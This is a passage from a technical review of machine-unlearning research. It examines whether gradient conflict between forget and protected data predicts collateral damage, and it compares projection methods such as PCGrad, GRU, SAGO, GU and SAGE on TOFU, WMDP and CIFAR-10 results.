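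Across the five forget sets, estimated hardness (κ) rose almost in proportion to the share replaced, with correlations of 0.994 and 0.986 for two versions of HAMU, the paper's unlearning algorithm. As both increased, HAMU and the other unlearning methods achieved smaller improvements in forgetting and protected performance.

But this is weak evidence that κ can forecast damage. Chen and colleagues correlated κ with the share replaced, not with the damage, and any measure of similarity that rose with that share would have ranked the sets equally well. They also varied the mix for only one class. They probably estimated κ during the runs, since the two versions of HAMU have separate correlations even though both started from the same model.

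Their language-model test compared only two cases. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU data and unlearned 400 question-and-answer pairs. In one case, the protected set also contained paraphrases of those pairs. The average κ was 0.00061 with the paraphrases and 0.00040 without. The researchers had limited both gradients to a maximum length of 1. If both gradients were that long, these κ values are cosines, and they are far below the 0.87 threshold for the researchers' usual requirement. HAMU improved forgetting and protected performance in both cases, as the theorem allows, but two cases are too few to establish that κ ranks forget sets by damage.

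The models also suited a first-order test because their loss on the protected data could still fall substantially. Before unlearning, Llama's loss was about 0.3 on both sets, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.74. In one experiment, further training on the protected data alone lowered its loss by 0.216. Kim and colleagues' model had fitted its protected answers far more closely, so its gradient on them was much smaller.

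A deletion request can have high hardness without requiring much damage. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the hardest forget set was a random sample of the training data, and even HAMU raised the protected loss when unlearning it. But in *Spectral Saliency*, a ResNet-18 retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 still got 94.6% of those images right, compared with 94.3% of new images. κ measures how hard it is to achieve a chosen amount of forgetting, which may be far more than retraining would produce.

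*Spectral Saliency* covers a wider range of models but does not report how strongly the gradients conflicted in any of them. Its experiments therefore cannot show whether conflict ranks forget sets by damage. They test whether removing weak components improves existing methods, and the results for protected performance are mixed:

- **Image generators:** In a model trained on CIFAR-10, removing weak components improved the quality of protected images for all five classes tested. In Stable Diffusion, it improved average quality.
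- **Image classifiers:** When ResNet-18 unlearned half of CIFAR-10, its results moved closer to retraining on average, but accuracy on protected images fell from 97.4% to 94.9%. Results varied considerably between runs.
- **Language model:** When Llama2-7B unlearned TOFU data with the paper's main method for degrading the original answers, model utility rose for forget sets of 1% and 10% but fell for 5%.

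If the weak components had mainly carried harmful conflict, removing them should have improved performance on the protected data more consistently. According to the paper, its theory is not a complete quantitative prediction of performance after unlearning.

### One step and a whole run

The theorem describes the gradients at the current weights, and the next step will change those weights. Chen and colleagues tracked hardness over 25 passes through the data, using the forget set in which they had replaced half the images. Hardness rose as unlearning continued, while the improvements slowed and then began to reverse. Their algorithm stops when κ exceeds κ₂, but in one of the two versions it stopped slightly after protected performance had begun to decline. κ was useful for monitoring the run, but its initial value would have underestimated the later difficulty.

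The number of updates also affects the result. In another CIFAR-10 test, Chen and colleagues varied the batch size. For the same number of passes through the data, halving the batch size doubles the number of updates.

| Batch size | Rise in forget loss | Change in protected loss | Accuracy on protected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.48 | −0.201 | 86.2% |
| 1,024 | 1.11 | −0.252 | 88.9% |
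| 512 | 2.65 | −0.246 | 88.8% |
| 256 | 6.04 | −0.146 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 14.7 | +0.416 | 72.7% |

All these runs began with the same type of conflict, but the protected loss fell in four of them and rose in the longest one. The smallest batches also had the noisiest gradients, so the extra steps may not explain all the damage.

Noise can lower the measured cosine and make the test too permissive. If it halves a true cosine of 0.95, the test would allow a forgetting requirement of up to 88% of the maximum, when the correct limit is 31%. The chosen step might then protect the sampled batch but harm the rest of the protected set.

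Recomputing the gradients at every step gives the developer some control over the total change in loss. When Chen and colleagues set a separate requirement for each layer, the final rise in forget loss was almost exactly proportional to the requirement per step. With one requirement for the whole model, the case their theorem covers, small requirements sometimes left the forget loss lower than at the start. In the Llama test, the version of HAMU that required the protected loss to fall at every step ended with a slight rise in that loss. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to first-order error, and a smaller learning rate corrected it.

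Curvature can even reverse the theorem's conclusion. Suppose p is zero because the model has fitted the protected data perfectly. Both κ and κ₂ are then zero, so the first-order test finds that the step can avoid damage. But if the protected loss curves upwards in every direction, any movement raises it. Chen and colleagues also derive a second-order condition. If the curvature is λ in every direction, damage is unavoidable when

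κ > ‖f‖‖p‖ − λQ.

When p is zero, the left side is zero and the right side is negative, so damage is unavoidable for any positive Q.

In the two-weight example, with curvatures of 20 and 2 and p set to zero, a plain ascent step that raises the forget loss by 0.1 to first order also raises the protected loss by 0.0091. The least harmful step with the same first-order effect on the forget loss raises the protected loss by 0.0053, and it moves along (0.15, 0.5), the same direction as the shift from retraining. In a real network, the smallest possible increase may be much lower if the protected loss is almost flat in many directions. Peng and colleagues found that a random step did negligible harm, which suggests that the loss is often this flat. Chen and colleagues do not use the second-order version in practice because it requires the Hessian and assumes positive curvature everywhere.

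The conflict during a run also depends on the unlearning method. Xiao and colleagues measured the average cosine between the forget and protected gradients under several methods and found conflict in all of them. The conflict was weakest under SAGO, which keeps only the parts of the forget update whose signs agree with the protected update. A forecast for a whole run would therefore need to account for how the method changes the gradients, even if the original model and both datasets stay the same.

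A limit on the final model holds whatever path unlearning takes. Wang and colleagues derive one for image generators from their activation overlap score, which they also call κ, although it is not a gradient product. Under their assumptions, any method that leaves an erasure error of ε must cause an error of at least κ(1 − ε)/L in preserving related concepts, where L is a constant. So if the overlap is above zero, no method can achieve both perfect erasure and perfect preservation.

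For the same L, the minimum error after perfect erasure would be about 3.3 times as high for "dog" as for "castle", because the minimum is proportional to the overlap score. The results of thirteen methods were consistent with this limit. But a large L would make the minimum very small, and a method can always do more damage than that.

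## What happens when the conflict is removed during unlearning

If gradient conflict causes collateral damage, removing the conflict during unlearning should reduce the damage. Several methods remove it, so their results can test whether conflict is a cause, which comparing forget sets cannot do. But these methods usually also change how far the weights move, how much the model forgets and how heavily it trains on protected data. Less damage is evidence that conflict was a cause only if these other changes cannot explain the improvement.

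### Changing the step

PCGrad, a method from multi-task training, removes the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another's. Xiao and colleagues adapted it to unlearning by giving priority to the protected data. At each step, the software computes f and p on fresh batches. If f·p is positive, it replaces f with

f − (f·p/‖p‖²)p,

which is perpendicular to p, and adds ordinary descent on the protected data. They apply the projection separately to each module of the network, so conflict in one module does not alter the update in another.

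Their own method, SAGO, sets the update for each weight separately. Where f and p have the same sign, ascent on the forget loss would raise the protected loss, so SAGO uses only −p. Where the signs differ, it uses only f, which raises the forget loss and lowers the protected loss.

*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gradient Rectified Unlearning, which adds a projection to existing unlearning methods. The method projects the whole gradient at once and adds no further descent. It averages p over recent batches to reduce noise, and it can limit the length of the projected gradient.

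The table compares the rules for f = (3, 4) and p = (2, −1), whose inner product is 2. The changes are first-order and given as multiples of the step size, with forgetting and protection weighted equally.

| Update | Direction | Change in forget loss | Change in protected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | (3, 4) | +25 | +2 |
| Ascent with protected descent | (1, 5) | +23 | −3 |
| Ascent with GRU | (2.2, 4.4) | +24.2 | 0 |
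| PCGrad | (0.2, 5.4) | +22.2 | −5 |
| SAGO | (−2, 4) | +10 | −8 |

SAGO reduces forgetting per step the most. If f and p have the same sign at every weight, it trains only on the protected data.

Adam can undo the projection. Its first step moves nearly every weight by the same amount, so it turns the GRU direction (2.2, 4.4) into (1, 1), which raises the protected loss. It does the same to the PCGrad direction. SAGO's direction becomes (−1, 1), which still lowers the protected loss, because rescaling each component of the update does not change its sign. Adam's running average of past gradients can still weaken this guarantee.

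### Protecting a whole set of gradients

*Geometric-Disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GU, which projects the forget gradient away from a group of protected gradients instead of their average. GU builds up a small set of mutually perpendicular directions from protected batches and removes the parts of the forget gradient that lie along them. It can keep parts that would lower the protected loss, by default up to half the length of the part of the forget gradient perpendicular to all of these directions.

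GU computes its protected gradients from a penalty on how far the model's outputs drift from those of the original model. The penalty and its gradient are zero before unlearning begins, so GU has nothing to project against until the outputs start to drift. GU also projects gradients only in the last few transformer blocks, the final normalisation and the output layer. In the earlier measurements by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the largest gradient products were in the first 11 layers and the output layer, so GU may leave much of the conflict in place.

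Zhou and colleagues rescale the gradients by Adam's factors before projecting, so that the projection suits the optimizer. But in the procedure they describe, Adam's step is perpendicular to the rescaled protected gradients rather than the original ones, so the protected loss can still change to first order.

### Looking one step ahead

Learning to Unlearn while Retaining (LUR), the method of Patel and Qiu, encourages the weights to move to places where the gradients conflict less. It takes a trial step of size α on the protected data and evaluates the unlearning objective at the new weights. If g is the gradient of that objective, a Taylor expansion gives

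objective after the trial step ≈ objective now − α(g·p).

Minimising the left side therefore favours a large positive g·p, which for gradient ascent means a negative f·p. Suppose two sets of weights both have an objective of 1.0, but g·p is 2 for one and −2 for the other. With α = 0.1, the look-ahead values are 0.8 and 1.2, so LUR favours the first. The software differentiates through the trial step, so the update depends on how the gradients change as the weights move. PCGrad, GRU and SAGO do not account for this change.

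Patel and Qiu tested LUR on image classifiers. In some tests, they deleted a random 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10. They also plotted gradient similarity during unlearning for one late convolutional layer to check that the method encourages alignment. A plot for one layer cannot show how much of any improvement came from that alignment.

### Results at similar levels of forgetting

The clearest gains come from Xiao and colleagues' experiments on the language model Zephyr-7B. They used WMDP texts as the forget data and Wikipedia text as the protected data, and tuned the methods to reach similar levels of forgetting before comparing general ability. SimNPO in the table is a variant of NPO that does not compare against the original model and averages over text length.

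| Accuracy after unlearning (%), from Xiao and colleagues | Biosecurity questions (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) | Cybersecurity questions (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| Ascent with protected descent | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| … with PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| … with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
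| NPO with protected descent | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| … with PCGrad | 32.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 | 57.5 |
| … with SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 58.5 |
| SimNPO with protected descent | 26.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 51.4 |
| … with PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 31.1 | 57.9 |
| … with SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 58.3 |

In the biosecurity test, PCGrad prevented about 80% of the loss of general ability caused by ascent with protected descent, and the two methods had almost the same accuracy on the hazardous questions. But that accuracy was already at chance, so it cannot show whether ascent with protected descent raised the forget loss much more than PCGrad did. If it did, that could explain some of the extra damage.

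Zhou and colleagues tested GU on TOFU with eight unlearning objectives, three sizes of Llama 3 model and three sizes of forget set. Their main measure is extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the rest as a prompt. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. The score should be low on forget data and high on protected data. Their version of model utility includes word overlap and preference for correct answers as well as answer probability.

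When Zhou and colleagues added GU to SimNPO, extraction strength fell by up to 62% on forget data and rose by up to 32% on protected data, and utility rose by up to 8%. These maxima do not come from a single run. The 62% reduction, from 0.310 to 0.118, occurred when the 8-billion-weight model unlearned 1% of the authors. In the same run, extraction strength on protected data rose only from 0.826 to 0.828. The results for the smallest model give a fuller picture:

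| Share of authors unlearned (SimNPO → SimNPO with GU, 1-billion-weight model) | Extraction strength, forget data | Extraction strength, protected data | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.282 → 0.120 | 0.634 → 0.626 | 0.590 → 0.595 |
| 5% | 0.207 → 0.114 | 0.487 → 0.527 | 0.570 → 0.577 |
| 10% | 0.184 → 0.110 | 0.464 → 0.535 | 0.578 → 0.588 |

Weaker forgetting cannot explain these gains, since GU made the model forget more. But projection removes part of the forget gradient, so with the same weights on the two losses it cannot increase forgetting to first order. The extra forgetting must come from something else, such as Adam's rescaling, a different protected loss or later changes in the gradients. Zhou and colleagues do not separate these effects or say whether the ordinary SimNPO runs used the same penalty on output changes.

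GU improved extraction strength on protected data in 66 of the 72 combinations of model, forget set and objective, and improved utility in 62. It worsened forgetting in 21. One of the larger gains at matched forgetting came with UNDIAL on the 3-billion-weight model, with 10% of the authors unlearned. Extraction strength rose from 0.354 to 0.787 on protected data and fell from 0.042 to 0.040 on forget data.

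Results on WMDP show why methods should be compared at similar levels of forgetting. After weighted gradient ascent, the model scored 24.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 25.5% on MMLU, both near chance. With GU, it kept more general ability, scoring 55.0% on MMLU. But it also kept much more of the hazardous knowledge, scoring 38.2% on the cybersecurity questions, compared with 44.5% before unlearning.

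### Could shorter steps explain the gains?

Projection always shortens a conflicting gradient, to √(1 − c²) of its length, where c is the cosine similarity between the forget and protected gradients. GRU could therefore protect a model just by changing it less. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by limiting the gradient's length without changing its direction. With this limit, gradient ascent still reduced model utility to zero, whereas ascent with GRU left it at 0.51.

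This test is weaker than it looks. The GRU results in the comparison are identical to those Wang and colleagues list elsewhere for a gradient length limit of 100, the loosest they list. If they used the same limit for plain ascent, it may rarely have taken effect. They also used a variant of Adam, which largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient, so shorter gradients don't necessarily produce shorter steps.

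A better test compares the methods at equal model utility. Wang and colleagues took weighted averages of the original and unlearned weights of Phi-1.5, choosing averages that kept 85%, 90% or 95% of the original utility. Averaging shrinks the change made by unlearning without altering its direction. They then compared the methods on forget quality, which is the logarithm of a statistical measure of how closely the model's answers match those of the retrained model. The best value is zero, and the original model scores −28.8 when the forget set is 5% of the authors.

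| Utility kept | Ascent | Ascent with GRU | NPO | NPO with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 | −8.6 | −15.7 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 | −20.1 | −12.9 |
| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 | −25.0 | −14.0 |

GRU evidently helped by altering the direction of the change to the model, not just by making it smaller. When the change from plain ascent was scaled down to give 90% utility, the model had hardly forgotten anything, while the GRU model had made substantial progress at the same utility. The results were similar with 10% of the authors.

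### Could protected data explain them?

GRU's use of protected data could also explain the results at equal utility. GRU needs p for its projection, while plain ascent and NPO never use protected data. Subtracting a multiple of p from the step is itself a form of training on that data. The fairer baseline is ascent combined with descent on protected data, shown here for Llama-2-7B on TOFU.

| Method, from Wang and colleagues | Forget quality, 5% of authors | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
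|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Ascent | −16.9 | 0.00 | −14.4 | 0.00 |
| Ascent with GRU | −3.5 | 0.52 | −12.2 | 0.31 |
| Ascent with protected descent | −13.5 | 0.55 | −13.9 | 0.39 |
| Ascent with protected descent and GRU | −12.4 | 0.56 | −11.8 | 0.54 |

Protected descent alone preserved more utility than plain ascent with GRU, and this was also true on Phi-1.5 for both forget-set sizes. Plain ascent with GRU had better forget quality in all four cases, but a model also scores better on that measure by avoiding collapse, since a retrained model does not produce gibberish. Adding GRU to protected descent improved both measures in every case, though utility rose by only about 0.01 when the forget set was 5% of the authors.

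Even that improvement may amount to a better balance between the two losses. The PCGrad step, applied to the whole gradient, is

f − (f·p/‖p‖²)p − p = f − (1 + f·p/‖p‖²)p.

This is ascent with protected descent, but with a larger weight on the protected data. In the example with f = (3, 4), the weight is 1.4 instead of 1. GRU works similarly when added to protected descent. If we ignore its averaging over batches, it raises the protected weight to f·p/‖p‖² whenever the developer chose a lower one. Both methods rebalance the losses at every step.

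Xiao and colleagues' biosecurity test suggests that rebalancing the losses matters a great deal, although they conclude that the key to better unlearning is reshaping the gradients instead. Applying PCGrad to the whole gradient, which is equivalent to changing one loss weight at each step, raised MMLU accuracy from 25.1% to 51.0%. Applying it to each module raised accuracy to 53.0%, and SAGO raised it to 54.1%. Whole-gradient PCGrad therefore achieved almost 90% of SAGO's gain.

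The comparison lacks a baseline that combines ascent on the forget data with descent on the protected data, using weights tuned for the best protected performance at the same level of forgetting. Xiao and colleagues varied the weights between 0.1 and 1, but only to match the baseline's forgetting. If a well-chosen fixed weight worked as well as PCGrad, there would be little reason to measure conflict at every step. If it did worse, the timing of the extra protection would matter, which would be better evidence that gradient conflict signals side effects.

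The adaptive weight also has a weakness when p is small, because the predicted harm is then small but the projection removes as much of f as it would for a large p in the same direction. In a model that fits its protected data closely, the direction of p may be mostly sampling noise, so projection could weaken forgetting without preventing any damage. Averaging p over batches, as GRU does, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

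### Did less conflict go with less damage?

Wang and colleagues tracked gradient conflict and protected loss while a model unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors. Under plain ascent and NPO, conflict increased sharply as the protected loss rose. With GRU, both stayed stable. This is consistent with conflict causing the damage, but damage can also produce conflict. Moving the weights along f changes p in proportion to Hf, which has a positive inner product with f wherever the protected loss curves upwards along f.

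In a more revealing comparison, Xiao and colleagues averaged the cosines over 100 steps of unlearning the cybersecurity texts. Here the first column uses ordinary losses, so a higher value means more conflict. The second column compares p with the combined gradient that the method steps against, so a higher value means better protection.

| Method | Cosine between f and p | Cosine between the combined gradient and p | MMLU after unlearning (%) |
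|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent with protected descent | 0.40 | 0.42 | 55.6 |
| PCGrad | 0.52 | 0.52 | 58.5 |
| SAGO | 0.35 | 0.57 | 59.7 |

PCGrad had the most conflict between the original gradients, yet it did less damage than ordinary ascent with protected descent. Ranking the three methods by the combined gradient's agreement with p gave the correct order of damage. First-order theory predicts this, because the effect on the protected loss depends on the actual weight change. With only three methods, the match is modest support for that prediction.

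It does, however, show that a high cosine between f and p need not mean serious damage if the method later removes the conflicting part. A developer who forecasts damage from f and p alone would rank PCGrad as the most harmful of the three.

### Damage outside the protected sample

A projection removes conflict only with the gradients used to compute it. After GRU's projection, the cosine between the update and the protected gradient is zero, but large losses of general ability can remain. In the WMDP biosecurity test by Wang and colleagues, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 30.3% under NPO and to 37.0% with GRU, so GRU prevented only about a quarter of the loss. The rest could come from losses in abilities that the protected data did not represent, from curvature, or from the Adam optimizer.

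Curvature also limits the theory behind GRU. Wang and colleagues prove that a projected step never leaves the protected loss higher than the original step would, but the proof assumes that the loss curves almost as sharply along the gradient as in the direction of greatest curvature. At a cosine of 0.5, the curvature along the gradient must be at least three quarters of the maximum. Peng and colleagues found that a tiny share of directions has far higher curvature than the rest, which suggests that real networks will often fail this condition.

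Protection generalises better to some data than to others. In the WMDP experiments by Xiao and colleagues, projecting against Wikipedia text preserved most of the model's performance on MMLU. They also made Llama3-8B-Instruct forget 50 famous people from the RWKU benchmark, using Wikipedia passages about other people as protected data. On questions about neighbours of the forgotten people, which were not in the protected set, the original model scored 85.1 for word overlap with the correct answers. NPO with protected descent reduced this to 13.1, PCGrad to 28.4 and SAGO to 41.7. PCGrad and SAGO also forgot the targets more thoroughly than the NPO baseline, so their higher scores did not come from weaker forgetting, but even under SAGO the score fell by about half.

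Wang and colleagues acknowledge that protected sets can be unrepresentative and propose a version, TRU, that uses only the forget set. TRU fine-tunes the model on each forget example, or on a small batch, to find the weight change that learning it would cause. It then adjusts that change using the gradient of the other forget examples and subtracts the result from the model. On Llama-2-7B with 10% of the TOFU authors, TRU reached a forget quality of −4.9 and a utility of 0.47, compared with −8.7 and 0.29 for NPO.

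The paper describes the adjustment as protecting the other forget examples, but the printed constraint prevents the removal of one example from *lowering* the loss on the others. To first order, this stops the removals from interfering with one another and does not protect any data. If the software follows the printed formula, TRU's good results are not evidence about conflict between forget and protected data.

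### Correcting a finished update

*SAGE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) edits the total weight change after unlearning ends. It measures damage by how much that change shifts the model's activations on protected data, whichever unlearning method produced it. For a linear layer, a weight change D shifts the output for an input activation a by Da. SAGE collects these input activations from a small protected sample, finds the directions in which they are strongest, and shrinks the parts of D that act along those directions.

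A simplified version of such a correction looks for a new change D′ that stays close to D but causes only small shifts on protected inputs. Penalising the squared shifts with strength λ multiplies the part of D along each principal input direction by 1/(1 + λs), where s is the average squared size of the protected activations in that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with s = 9 keeps 10% of the change, and one with s = 0.1 keeps 91%. SAGE also has a closed-form solution and a gradual reduction, though its exact formula may differ.

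This tests activation overlap more than gradient conflict. SAGE does not use error signals from the protected answers, so it reduces a shift whether it would help or harm them. It also does not retrain the model on protected data. *SAGE* reports better retention across several unlearning methods, model sizes and benchmarks. If forgetting stayed the same, such gains would support the view that shifts in protected activations cause damage. The comparison should also include shrinking the whole update uniformly, as Wang and colleagues did, because SAGE always makes the update smaller in some directions.

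### Conflict among the forget examples

Forget examples can also conflict with one another, and projecting against p does not address this. Ye and colleagues studied this conflict in unlearning methods that replace real facts with invented ones. If one invented passage gives a person's birthplace as Oslo and another gives it as Lima, training pulls the weights in opposing directions. This may disturb other knowledge without the model settling on either answer.

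An average gradient can hide harm to protected data. Suppose two forget examples have gradients (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and the protected gradient is (0, −1). The average forget gradient is (0, 1). Its dot product with the protected gradient is negative, so the comparison predicts no harm from gradient ascent on the forget examples. The average also suggests that the first weight will not move. But if the examples appear in separate batches, that weight swings back and forth by five times the step size. These swings can raise the protected loss if it curves sharply along that weight.

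Ye and colleagues also identify a cause of damage unrelated to conflicting gradients. Training on invented facts, even consistent ones, can make a model more likely to fabricate answers on other subjects. Their extension of RWKU therefore measures fabrication separately and includes a procedure for removing conflicts among the training examples. Any damage that remains after that procedure could come from the false targets themselves or from conflict with the protected data.
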